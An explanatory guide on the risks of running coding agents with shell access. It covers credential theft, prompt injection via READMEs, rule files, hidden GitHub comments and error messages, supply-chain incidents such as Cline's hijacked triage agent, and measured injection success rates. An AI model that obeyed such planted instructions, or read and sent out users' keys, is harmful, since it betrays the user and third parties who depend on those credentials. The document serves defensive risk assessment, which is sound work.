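# Deciding whether to run an AI agent that cannot be securely sandboxed

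## What an agent with shell access can reach, and why that poses a decision

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to do software work on a computer. It reads and edits files, runs commands and checks the results. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two well-known examples. Some programmers avoided the word "agent" because it had so many meanings. One of them, Willison (2025), settled on a definition in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal."

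The loop in which an agent chooses and runs commands matters more than the tools it has. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives the example of a user who asks for failing tests to be fixed. The agent runs the tests, reads the errors, searches for the relevant source files, reads and edits them, and runs the tests again. The model picks each step after seeing the result of the last one, without a list written in advance, and a single task can chain dozens of steps. The model usually runs in the provider's data centre. A smaller program on the user's machine, called the harness, passes text to the model, gets the next command back and executes it.

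### Running as the user

An agent with shell access can run any command on a computer with the rights of the account it runs under, which on a developer's laptop is normally the developer's own. Anthropic writes, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." Wiesen, an OpenAI engineer, writes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that Codex runs with a real user's permissions and so "can do everything the user can do" unless something restricts it.

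An agent that runs under a user's account can open the same files as the user. The operating system checks a file's permissions against the account a program runs under, and every program the agent starts runs under the user's account too. Unix permissions therefore cannot separate a command that the user ran from one that the agent ran, as the blog post *Your coding agent has your keys* explains. Even if a developer has set a key file so that no other account can read it, the agent still can, because it runs under the developer's account.

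The agent can read the SSH folder in the user's home directory, which holds the keys for logging in to other machines, and the files where cloud providers' command-line tools keep their credentials. It may not even need to open a file, since many developers put API keys in environment variables, named values that a shell passes to every program it starts. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) calls this inherited reach "ambient authority", because the agent has it as a result of where it runs and nobody granted it for the task. These keys and credentials, like a logged-in browser session, are secrets, meaning that they grant access to whoever holds them. Agents can also make extra copies of secrets. Claude Code saves each message and command result as plain text in the home directory, so a token that the agent printed while debugging may be stored in a second place on the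 disk.

Text editors and package installers have the same reach as an agent with shell access, and developers have lived with that for decades. The reach itself is not a defect in the product. But an editor does what its programmers wrote, while an agent decides what to run based on text it has just read, some of it written by strangers.

Vendors limit what their agents can do by default, but they restrict reading less than a newcomer might expect. Codex starts inside a sandbox, a boundary that limits which files, programs and network addresses an agent can reach. By default it can write only in the working folder and has no internet access, but Wiesen notes that it can read files almost anywhere. Claude Code has a sandbox for shell commands that users can switch on. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, it also leaves the whole computer readable by default, except for certain denied directories.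 When that sandbox is off, the main barrier is a permission check. In current versions, an automatic classifier performs most of these checks, and users approve each command only if they choose a mode that requires it.

### What a copied SSH key opens

SSH (Secure Shell) is a standard way to log in to another computer and run commands on it, usually with a pair of keys. SSH Communications Security's *What is SSH Public Key Authentication?* explains that the user copies the public key to the server, which records it as authorised, and keeps the private key in a file. At login, the client names an account and sends the public key, and the server checks that the key is authorised for that account. The client then uses the private key to sign a value unique to the session, and the server verifies the signature with the public key. The private key never crosses the network, and someone who records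 a login cannot replay it.

All of that protects against eavesdroppers but not against someone who copies the key file, because the signature is the whole proof of identity. SSH Communications Security warns that anyone who obtains the private key can try to log in as its owner. The owner still has the original, so nothing looks missing. A passphrase helps, since the thief then needs that as well, but keys used by scripts often have none because nobody is there to type it. The US standards agency NIST (2016) noted that a compromised SSH key often gives high privileges, and NVIDIA names the SSH folder as a major target for theft because it can give access to other systems. The damage can therefore extend far beyond the files on the laptop.

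### Hijacked agents and malicious agents

Prompt injection is text placed where an agent will read it, written to make the agent follow an attacker's instructions. Willison coined the term by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which a database executes data as commands. The model receives the user's request, web pages and file contents as one sequence of text. Willison (2025) writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that models cannot reliably judge how much weight to give an instruction based on its source. Telling the model to ignore instructions in files does little to fix this, because a coding agent often has to follow them, for example when it uses an installation guide.

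The victim of a prompt injection is the user. People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which a user tricks a model into saying something its vendor has forbidden. A developer who confuses the two may conclude that prompt injection only embarrasses the vendor and doesn't affect them.

The planted text can be invisible to people. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched some 143 million issues, pull requests and comments on GitHub, the code-hosting site, for text that the site does not display but that an agent receives in full. One item from July 2026 would have looked to a maintainer like a routine bug report about Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. In a hidden comment, the attacker invented a "maintenance verification mode" for the project's own issue-sorting agent and instructed the agent to copy an access token to a place where a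 later step could leak it.

A hijacked agent is an honest one that obeys such a comment and so carries out an attacker's instructions. Goel calls the underlying assumption "benign but fallible". A malicious agent works against the user without any injected text, through its model, its tools or its own behaviour. Someone may have tampered with the model in training, a plug-in may contain hostile code, or the model may pursue its task by means the user would never have allowed.

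The difference between a hijacked agent and a malicious one affects which protections help. A user can make hijacking less likely by controlling what the agent reads, for instance by limiting it to projects they wrote themselves. This does little against a malicious agent, which can do harm without reading a stranger's text. Keeping a key off the machine prevents either kind of agent from stealing it there.

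### From a README to a stolen key

A README is the file that introduces a software project and explains how to install it. *You Told Me to Do It* (Kao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways an attacker can get a malicious README in front of an agent. The attacker can publish a project and promote it, slip a change into the documentation of a popular project, or alter a page that the documentation links to. The attacker only edits text and never touches the victim's computer.

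Suppose a user then asks the agent to set up the project by following its README, and one of the setup steps runs a script with an ordinary-sounding name. In test cases from *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), the script collects SSH keys and cloud credentials and sends them to an outside server, disguised as a routine check. If the script also does its stated job, the project works, the agent reports success and the user has no reason to look further.

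In this story, the model runs an install script, as a hurried developer might, and the script carries out the theft with the user's permissions. The model never has to decide to steal anything. A model that would refuse an explicit request to send private keys to a stranger may never receive one. Its chance to prevent the theft comes earlier, when it could read the script before running it.

Kao and colleagues tested a blunter version, in which the README itself contained the instruction to send a private file away. In their main experiments the agent sent the file in up to 85% of trials, though it ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model well behind today's. They also asked fifteen people to check the doctored READMEs for clarity, without mentioning security, and none identified the planted instruction as suspicious. Readers on their guard would presumably catch more, but most people skim a README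 without thinking much about security.

Willison calls the combination that makes such a theft possible the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. In the README case, these are the keys in the home directory, the README, and the laptop's internet connection. If any one is missing, this theft fails. Kao and colleagues happened to show this with a second agent, OpenDevin, which ran in a container (an isolated environment that shares the host's operating system kernel). The hijacked agent found the target file and issued the command to copy it to the attacker's server, but the container blocked outbound traffic, so the copy failed.

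Of the three parts, untrusted content is the hardest to give up, because a coding agent is much less useful if it cannot read outside documentation, bug reports or packages. Outbound traffic is easier to restrict, and OpenAI does so for its own staff. *Running Codex safely* describes a list of expected destinations, with approval required for unfamiliar ones. But almost any web request can carry data, and Anthropic warns that even allowing a broad domain such as github.com can let data out. Limits on file access matter here too, because an agent that can alter system files may be able to give itself network access. Users have the most control over private data, at least when the task does not need it.

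The trifecta is a test only for data theft. An agent with no network connection can still delete a week's work. A malicious agent can also steal data without being exposed to untrusted content, as long as it can read private data and send it out.

### Sandboxes and determined attackers

A determined attacker picks a target, studies its defences, adapts and tries many times. Some of the people behind the GitHub attacks had at least begun to work this way. Nakibly and Babo found only 43 attacks in all those issues, pull requests and comments, but about one in five named the target agent's real tools or output fields, so whoever wrote them had read the project's setup first.

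A sandbox can meaningfully restrict an agent, as the OpenDevin result shows, but no sandbox is certain to hold against a determined attacker who keeps looking for a gap. Vendors acknowledge this. Zed, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, tells users that its sandbox "dramatically reduces" the risk of attack but does not eliminate it, because operating systems have had bugs in their security features and Zed's own code may have some too. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that development containers provide "substantial protection" but do not prevent every attack.

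An imperfect barrier is much less effective against an attacker who can keep trying. Willison complains about products that promise to detect 95% of prompt injections, which is a failing grade in web security. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, or about 64% for twenty attempts and 92% for fifty. An attacker who adapts after each failure should do better.

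The formula fits filters better than sandboxes. A sandbox with no relevant flaw blocks the same attack every time, but an attacker who has found a flaw can use it whenever they like. The risk therefore depends on whether anyone skilled enough to find a flaw thinks the machine is worth the effort. Someone who wants a particular company's keys will test a sandbox much harder than a trap left in a public README for whoever comes along.

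If the stronger claim were true, running an agent on a machine that holds valuable keys would expose them to anyone who could get the agent to read a paragraph, and there would be little to decide. If only the weaker claim is true, the decision still depends on who might attack the machine and what they would find there. The answers are different for a student's laptop and the workstation of someone who administers a bank's servers.

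### The four choices

The person deciding can do one of four things, and the second and third combine well.

- Run the agent as it is, on the everyday machine, with the secrets in place and whatever protections the product switches on.
- Run it with the secrets removed. The machine stays the same, but the keys and tokens move to where the agent cannot read them. OpenAI does something similar in the hosted version of Codex, which can use secrets while it sets up a project and deletes them before the agent starts.
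- Run it on another machine, such as a spare laptop, a rented server or the vendor's cloud, which holds only what the task needs. This works as long as it stays true. Anything copied across for convenience is back within reach, and so are the credentials that the agent uses to log in to its own provider.
- Do not run it. A person does the work, or consults a model that has no tools and copies the useful parts over by hand. The price is whatever time the agent would have saved, which for some tasks is a few minutes and for others several days.

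## Listing the secrets within reach and what their theft would cost

Which of these choices makes sense depends first on what a thief would find on the machine, and a developer is unlikely to know that from memory. In *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding leaked credentials, counted the secrets on almost 7,000 machines infected by a worm called Shai-Hulud 2. It found more than ten on 44% of the machines and more than a hundred on 5%. About six in ten of the machines were build servers rather than personal computers, so the counts are only a rough guide to what a laptop holds.

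### Making the inventory

Malware can reach the same secrets as an agent running in the same account, so a good place to start the list is where thieves have already looked. GitGuardian's *S1ngularity Scanner*, a free program released after a large theft in August 2025, checks the shell's environment variables, the token stored by GitHub's command-line tool, the settings file for the package installer npm, and the .env files in which many projects store passwords and keys. Malware used in a May 2026 theft also took SSH private keys and cloud credentials, according to a GitHub advisory (2026). Kurmi (2026), in *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back*, counted more than 100 file paths that this malware searched, including those of cryptocurrency wallets, AI tools and messaging apps.

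On a machine that already runs an agent, the places to check also include the agent's saved conversations and the configuration files for MCP (Model Context Protocol), a standard for connecting models to outside tools. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in exposed MCP configuration files.

For each secret, the owner needs to know what it gives access to, when it expires, how to revoke it and who would be harmed if it were stolen. The usual answers are below, but a service's settings can change them.

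| Secret | What it opens | How long it stays valid | How to revoke it | Who is harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSH private key | Every server and code host that lists its public key | Normally no expiry | Delete the public key from each server separately | The servers' owners and users |
| Running ssh-agent | The same servers, while the thief can run programs on the machine | Until it stops or its keys time out | Stop it, then check the servers for changes | The same people |
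| Cloud token | Whatever its role allows, such as databases, storage and rented machines | Hours for temporary tokens, no expiry for many access keys | Delete the key in the provider's console; temporary tokens may run until they expire | Whoever pays the bill, and people whose data is stored there |
| Package-publishing token | New releases of the owner's packages | Days to indefinitely, depending on the registry | Delete it at the registry | Everyone who installs a bad release |
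| API key | One service, at the owner's expense | Often until someone deletes it | Delete it in the service's settings | The payer, and anyone whose data the service holds |
| Browser session | Any site where the user is logged in | Hours to months | Sign out of all devices, where the site offers this | The user, their contacts and their employer |
| Password store | Every account in it, if the thief can unlock it | Until the owner changes each password | Change the passwords one by one | The user, and anyone who shares those accounts |

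ssh-agent, a program unrelated to AI agents, keeps unlocked SSH keys in memory and signs logins for other programs in the user's account. A thief can't normally copy a key out of it, but malware on the laptop can use it to sign a login. A passphrase on the key file doesn't prevent this while ssh-agent holds the unlocked key. Browser sessions have a similar weakness because the stored cookie shows that the user has already logged in. A thief who copies the cookie can often skip both the password and the second factor.

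Some secrets on the list will no longer work. SC Media reports that only 3,760 of the 33,185 different secrets in GitGuardian's data still worked when the company checked them. A developer should test old keys before estimating the harm their theft would do, and delete the ones nobody uses.

### The Nx, Cline and TanStack thefts

Three recent thefts show what happens once someone has these secrets. The attacker got in through an AI agent in only one of them, but all three help estimate losses, because a stolen token gives the same access whether an agent or an ordinary script took it.

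Nx is a build tool for JavaScript projects with about six million installs a week. Malicious versions of it appeared on npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages, on 26 August 2025 and stayed there for four hours. *S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025), the maintainers' own account, traces the attack to a carelessly written automated check on GitHub. The check executed shell commands that an attacker had hidden in the title of a proposed code change, which eventually gave the attacker the project's npm token. No AI was involved up to this point.

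The attacker used AI later, as a tool on the victims' machines. The malware first collected environment variables, GitHub tokens and npm tokens with ordinary code. It then looked for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q, started any it found with their permission checks switched off, and told them to search the disk for interesting files. *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, an analysis by the cloud security company Wiz, found that the AI search yielded little. About half of the victims had such a tool installed (GitGuardian's *The Nx "s1ngularity" Attack* (2025) put it at a third of affected systems). Many of the tools weren't set up properly, and Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests. The 20,000 or so files that leaked this way contained fewer than 100 valid secrets, while the whole attack leaked more than 2,000. A current model would presumably search better, but most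 of the valuable tokens were in places that a fixed script could find.

Wiz counted more than 1,700 users whose secrets became public. In a second wave, attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make public over 6,700 private repositories from at least 480 accounts, and Wiz found thousands of other valid credentials in those repositories. One developer's token could therefore expose the secrets of colleagues who had never installed Nx.

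In the Cline incident, the attack came through an AI agent. In December 2025 the makers of Cline, a coding agent, set up an automated job in which Claude sorted incoming bug reports. The job let Claude run shell commands, and any GitHub user could file a report. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that instructions in a report's title could hijack this agent. The agent couldn't publish anything, but it shared a build cache with a release job that could. An attacker could plant files in that cache and reach the publishing credentials. Cline now calls such a setup "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access."

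The timeline in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) shows that an attacker filed an issue containing injected instructions on 28 January 2026. On 17 February someone used Cline's npm token to publish a trojanized release, which was the genuine program altered to also install OpenClaw, an unrelated open-source agent, on the user's machine. The release was available for about eight hours, and Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026) cites an estimate of roughly 4,000 downloads from the security company StepSecurity. Cline rates the harm as low because OpenClaw is legitimate software, but that was luck, since the same token could have published a credential stealer.

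On 11 May 2026 an attacker took six minutes to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of open-source JavaScript libraries. According to TanStack's *Postmortem* (2026), the attacker planted files in a build cache, as in the Cline case, and when the release job loaded them, took over its temporary right to publish. The attacker never stole an npm token, and short-lived credentials gave no protection because they were already inside the job. The break-in involved no AI agent, but Kurmi found that after the theft the malware left hooks in Claude Code and VS Code, where it could survive a restart.

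An outside researcher reported the malicious packages within about 20 minutes, which was too late for Grafana Labs, a company that makes monitoring software. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) says its build machines first ran the malicious code at 19:21, less than a minute after the first packages appeared. The company replaced the credentials it thought had leaked but missed one. Someone used it to copy all of the company's repositories and demanded a ransom, which Grafana Labs refused to pay.

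### What a new key undoes

Replacing a stolen key stops the thief from using it, and sometimes little else is needed. The TanStack malware also reached two OpenAI employees' devices and took a limited set of credentials from internal code repositories. Those repositories held certificates that prove an app comes from OpenAI, so the company replaced the certificates, though it found no sign that anyone had misused them.

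Even this was slow. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) told Mac users to update their apps by 12 June, a month after the announcement. Revoking the old certificate at once could have blocked new downloads and first launches of genuine apps, so OpenAI delayed revoking it and had Apple's checks reject newly signed fakes in the meantime. Other keys that many people or programs depend on have the same problem, and GitGuardian says teams leave leaked keys in place because they fear outages.

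Some losses remain after every key has changed:

- Source code and personal data stay copied. GitHub took down the repositories from the Nx theft, but anyone could have downloaded them first. Grafana Labs lost private code along with business contacts' names and email addresses.
- A poisoned release runs on other people's machines. npm doesn't let maintainers withdraw a version that other packages depend on, so TanStack had to wait for npm's staff while people could still install the malware. Withdrawing a release does nothing for those who already have it.
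- A back door can outlast the key that let the thief in. If malware is still on the laptop, it can steal the replacement keys too, so the owner should create them on a clean machine.

The malware from the TanStack attack could wipe a machine when the owner revoked a stolen token, which complicated the order of these steps. *When Revoking a Token Wipes a Machine*, by the software company Infinum, describes the company's plan to disconnect any infected machine and copy its disk before replacing credentials. This protects files and evidence, but the stolen keys keep working in the meantime. A developer with good backups should probably revoke the important keys immediately, using another device, since the laptop needs wiping anyway.

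Revocation can also fail without anyone noticing. When a security researcher made Cline's flaw public on 9 February, the team started replacing credentials within 30 minutes but deleted the wrong npm token. npm's management page then showed no active tokens, but the exposed one kept working until the bad release eight days later. Cline now tests whether the old credential has stopped working. Grafana Labs also wrongly believed its list was complete. Both cases are good reasons to write the inventory before anything happens, with enough detail to identify each key.

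### How long the owner has

If a key becomes public, its owner has only minutes to revoke it before outsiders find it. Codatus' *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026) describes a test in which the company put working AWS (Amazon Web Services) keys in 75 private repositories and made the repositories public for between one minute and twelve hours. Outsiders began to find the keys after about six minutes. They were even faster in older tests, and ThreatDown's *Gone in 60 seconds* reports that someone used a key leaked on GitHub within 127 seconds and one leaked on npm within 60. Some of these outsiders are harmless. When SANS Internet Storm Center posted AWS keys on GitHub, attempts to use them started within minutes, but almost all came from a single company.

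Even without an attacker, an agent can publish a key by including it in a commit. GitGuardian found that commits co-written with Claude Code leaked secrets at about twice the usual rate on public GitHub. Claude Code may not have caused the difference, because the people who use it may work on different projects or be less careful.

A thief who keeps the key private may take longer. At Grafana Labs, 60 hours passed between the leak and the first malicious change to its code. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) describes thieves who used language models to automate part of the work and got from a developer's local environment to full control of a cloud account in under 72 hours. Someone who notices a theft the same day therefore has a fair chance of preventing the worst damage.

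People often don't notice that their secrets have been stolen. Wiz contacted more than 50 large organisations after the Nx theft, and the vast majority said they hadn't known they were affected. More than a day after GitHub had removed the repositories with the leaked secrets, almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked. The share fell to about 5% only when GitHub revoked them in bulk. Over 40% of the leaked npm tokens were still valid when Wiz published its analysis. Leaked keys can keep working for years if no company like GitHub revokes them. Of the valid secrets that GitGuardian found in public repositories in 2022, 64% still worked four years later.

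Grafana Labs provides the best evidence here of what a theft costs a company, although it reported the work involved rather than the money spent. The thief never reached customers' production systems, but Grafana's engineers still carried out 3,800 reviews of code changes, scanned 1,200 repositories, audited 280 GitHub applications and froze non-critical changes for about eight days. If each review took half an hour and an engineer's time costs $100 an hour, the reviews alone cost $190,000.

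### One developer's laptop

In this example, a freelance developer maintains a web shop for one client and publishes a small open-source package. Their laptop holds an SSH key for GitHub and two of the client's servers, an AWS access key with administrator rights, an npm token, three API keys with a combined spending limit of $500, a logged-in browser and a locked password store. All amounts below are assumptions, including the $100 an hour for the developer's time.

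In the low case, a thief copies everything, but the developer notices the same day, before anyone has used it. The developer loses the time it takes to replace the keys, check the logs and reinstall the laptop. In the high case, the thief has several days to use what was copied before the developer notices.

| Item | Low | High | What happens in the high case |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSH key and ssh-agent | $200 | $34,200 | The thief copies the shop's code and leaves a back door; rebuilding the servers costs $4,000, and the client leaves, taking $30,000 of work |
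| AWS access key | $400 | $120,400 | The thief runs up a $20,000 bill and copies 10,000 customer records, at $10 each for legal advice and notices |
| npm token | $200 | $220,200 | 100 other developers install a poisoned release, and each loses $2,200 |
| API keys | $200 | $700 | The thief uses up the spending limit |
| Browser sessions | $100 | $100 | They open accounts already counted above |
| Password store | $300 | $300 | It stays locked, but the developer changes the passwords anyway |
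| Laptop | $800 | $800 | The developer wipes it and sets it up again |
| **Total** | **$2,200** | **$376,700** | |

The $2,200 for each developer who installs the poisoned release is the low total again, which assumes that they all notice in time. The total for this row depends almost entirely on the package's popularity. With Cline's 4,000 downloads, it would be $8.8 million, though many downloads are automated and one person can account for several. A maintainer of a widely used package should probably consider the publishing token before any other secret on the machine.

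In the high estimate, the developer loses about $33,000, the client $124,000 and the package's users $220,000, unless the client or some of the users recover their money from the developer. A developer who counts only their own loss would leave out more than 90% of the damage.

Both totals are losses if a theft happens, so the developer also needs to know how likely a theft is before weighing them against the agent's benefits. Even without that likelihood, the table shows that the AWS key and the npm token are the secrets to move first, because they account for about 90% of the high figure. But deleting the AWS key from the laptop would barely reduce the possible loss if the browser stayed logged in to the same AWS account.

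## How likely the agent is to be hijacked

The freelance developer's high estimate of $376,700 is of little use without a probability. The probability of hijacking depends on the chance that someone puts an injection where the agent will read it and the chance that the agent then follows it. Researchers have measured the second many times in the laboratory, but there is little evidence about the first.

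### Why prompt injection persists

A language model processes text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Before each step, the harness joins the vendor's instructions, the user's request, the files the agent has opened and the output of its commands into one sequence of tokens. The model predicts the next token, adds it to the sequence and repeats. No step in this process separates instructions from material the agent is only meant to work on. The harness can label a web page as untrusted, but the label is also made of tokens, and nothing guarantees that the model will ignore instructions in the page.

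Databases had what looks like the same problem, and programmers solved it. Some websites build a database command by pasting in text a visitor typed, such as a surname. In an SQL injection, the visitor instead types a piece of SQL, the language of database commands, which can change what the command does. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the command with a gap for the surname, and the database works out the command's structure before filling the gap, so it can only treat what the visitor typed as a surname.

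In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warns security professionals not to expect a fix for prompt injection like the one for SQL injection. He argues that databases handle commands and values differently, so a programmer can enforce the difference. Inside a model "there is only ever 'next token'", so there is no such difference to enforce. He prefers to compare a model to a confused deputy, a privileged program that an outsider tricks into misusing its privileges. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable".

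The available defences therefore make an attack less likely to succeed but don't rule it out. Developers train models to put the user's instructions above anything in a file. They also mark outside text as data and run detectors over it. David C supports making attacks harder in these ways, though he distrusts filters that look for known phrases, since an attacker can reword them. He wants ordinary code to set firm limits on what the agent can do, and thinks a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a bad use for a language model.

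His argument shows that models have no built-in boundary, but not how often they fail. People read their manager's orders and a swindler's emails with the same eyes, yet most usually avoid being fooled. A model might learn to do much better, so tests are needed to measure the failure rate.

### Success rates in tests

*How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of two popular coding assistants, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. The researchers wrote 314 attack texts covering 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what intruders do once they reach a computer. They hid each text in a rule file, which holds a project's coding conventions and which the assistant loads before it starts. They then gave the assistant a normal task in one of five real codebases and recorded the commands it ran. The share of attempts that achieved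 the attacker's goal ranged from 41% to 84%.

The assistants also supplied skill that the attacker lacked, so an attacker who knows nothing about the victim's computer can leave the details to the agent. When the payload was a request for cloud credentials, one assistant started searching the whole disk, found this too slow and switched to the home directory. Removing the assistant's access to the terminal didn't fully solve the problem, because the assistant could still write the harmful commands into source code that the developer would run later.

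The 84% figure doesn't apply to a current agent, because the tests date from 2025 and used models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A rule file is also an unusually good place to hide malicious instructions, since its purpose is to tell the agent what to do. Kao and colleagues' doctored READMEs had a similar advantage, because the user had asked the agent to follow them.

Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CARI*, measured how much the hiding place matters. In their scenario, the attacker controls a live part of the software that the agent is working on, such as a backend service run by another team. The agent calls the service while debugging. The service returns an error message with an invented explanation and some "recovery" steps, which are the attack. The researchers put exactly the same text in three places and told the agent to look at each:

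| Where the text appeared | Success with GPT-5.4-mini | Success with Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A debugging document | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| A log of the failure | 35.6% | 57.8% |
| An error message in reply to the agent's own request | 93.3% | 97.8% |

Each figure comes from only 45 trials, but the differences are too large to be due to chance. A model could appear nearly immune on a benchmark that hides its attacks in documents, yet follow injected instructions almost every time when they come from a failing test.

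The main experiment combined ten attacks, five models and four programming languages, with 15 trials of each combination. The attacks succeeded in 2,845 of 3,000 trials, or 94.8%. In one attack, the error message led the agent to send an SSH private key to an outside address in 294 of 300 trials. The key was fake and the address belonged to the researchers.

All of those trials used a bare research harness. In the finished products, the attacks' success rate fell to 61.3% for Codex with GPT-5.4-mini and 58.7% for Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agent still leaked the SSH key in 93.3% of trials with Codex and 60% with Claude Code. Both products completely stopped two other attacks, one that loosened a file's permissions and one that added the attacker's key to a list of authorised keys. When Fu and colleagues replaced the explicit commands in those two attacks with vaguer diagnostic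 language, the success rate rose from zero to between 33% and 47%, so the products' resistance depended at least partly on the attacks' wording.

Adding a line to the agent's settings is unlikely to solve this. With a general warning that tool output may be misleading, attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 still succeeded 94.7% of the time. A strict policy against handling secrets, sending data out and similar actions cut that to 6.0%, but the agent then completed only 60.7% of comparable legitimate tasks, and only 20.7% when it ran on GPT-5.4-mini.

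The experiment used a small to-do application, and the models were older or smaller than the best ones now available. Few strangers control a service that a given developer's agent calls while debugging. Posting text on a public project is much easier and can be enough to hijack an agent. Security researchers reported in April 2026 that text in pull requests (proposed code changes) and comments had made agents from three vendors leak secrets.

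### The latest models

Current models resist injection much better. Anthropic and OpenAI publish a system card, a report on safety tests, with each major model, and the cards now include injection results. VentureBeat, Digital Applied (2026) and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* report these figures for Anthropic's models in 2026:

| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Attack success rate |
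|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | Coding | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a desktop, without extra safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacker | 200 per scenario | 2.09% |
| Claude Fable 5 (June) | The same | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | General benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan | 15 | 5.5% |
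| Claude Opus 5 (July) | The same | 15 | 2.0% |

The setting matters at least as much as the model. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack while coding, but when it operated a desktop by looking at windows and clicking, it failed 78.6% of the time, given enough attempts. Extra safeguards only reduced that to 57.1%. A developer who lets a coding agent also control the browser and desktop shouldn't rely on its coding score.

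In browser tests, attackers failed against Opus 5 in all 129 scenarios. If the scenarios were a random sample, the true rate of successful attacks could still be about 2%. In September, Anthropic reported a further improvement against indirect injection with Fable 5.1.

OpenAI separates direct attacks, which arrive through the chat, from indirect ones, which arrive through tools and outside content. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that the model withstood 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones in OpenAI's October tests, so indirect attacks succeeded almost 300 times as often. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern in an earlier model. The indirect figure is the relevant one when choosing a coding agent, since a README or an issue reaches the agent that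 way.

The 2.87% for GPT-6 Sol and the 2.0% for Opus 5 come from different tests, so they don't show which model is safer. Both companies released newer models in November, GPT-6.2 and Fable 5.2, which may do better than either.

Fable's safeguards pass certain requests to an older or weaker fallback model, so the model that reads an injection isn't always the one the user chose. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that every successful break in the attack tests on the Fable 5.1 card happened on the fallback. A user who picks Fable for its resistance to injection should therefore also check the fallback's score.

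### Repeated tries

If each try succeeds with probability *s*, at least one of *k* independent tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ, the formula used earlier for a filter that misses 5% of attacks. At *s* = 1%, the probability is 9.6% for ten tries and 63% for a hundred. An attacker needs 69 tries for an even chance of success, or 693 if a better model cuts *s* to 0.1%. Each tenfold reduction in *s* means the attacker needs about ten times as many tries. This is a serious obstacle if the attacker must file every try as a public bug report, but a minor one if a script can automate them.

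Real attempts are rarely independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's results for that 2025 model at three numbers of attempts:

| Attempts | Measured success | Success if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The formula works fairly well for ten attempts but badly for a hundred, probably because *s* varies between situations. Some combinations of task and attack goal quickly lead to a successful attack, while others defeat nearly every attempt, so extra attempts against them add little. If so, the correct figure is the average of 1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ over all situations, which is never higher than the formula gives using the average *s*.

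In a simple case, half of all agents never obey an injection and the other half obey 2% of the time, so the average success rate is 1%. At least one of a hundred tries then succeeds against 43% of the agents, compared with the 63% from the formula, and more tries can never raise that share above 50%. But owners seldom know which half their agent is in, and for an agent in the weaker half, the chance that at least one of a hundred tries succeeds is 87%.

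Dependence between attempts can also favour the attacker. An attacker who learns from each failure has a higher *s* on the next attempt, so the formula underestimates the risk. A text that works against one copy of an agent will probably also work against many others, because they run the same model with similar instructions. An attacker who succeeds once can reuse the text on every user.

The attacker can also practise in private. Anyone can buy access to Codex or Claude Code, set it up like the victim's, test attacks until one works, and publish only that one. The victim then faces a single attempt with a high chance of success. David C recommends watching for failed tool calls, since attackers need to refine their attacks. This is good advice for a company whose agent exists only on its own servers, but it helps less if the agent is an off-the-shelf product.

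A published attack success rate can be a share of attempts or a share of targets, and readers of a system card need to know which. In an earlier browser test, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts per environment and reported that 1.4% of all attempts succeeded against Opus 4.5 with its improved safeguards. If the attempts were independent, at least one would have succeeded in about 76% of environments. The true share of environments was probably lower, for the reason given above, but it could easily have been many times 1.4%.

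### Attackers who adapt

Many benchmarks use a fixed set of attacks. A developer can improve the score by training a model on similar texts or building a filter that recognises them. The improvement may be real, but an attacker can study the defence and write a new attack that it handles badly.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), the standard reference on this point, tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. In the original evaluations, attacks on most of these defences had succeeded close to 0% of the time. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, using automated search and human testers, they broke most of the twelve more than 90% of the time. The earlier results had mainly shown that the defences could stop attacks that weren't designed to beat them. Fu and colleagues saw the same effect on a small scale when attacks that Codex and Claude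 Code had blocked succeeded after being reworded.

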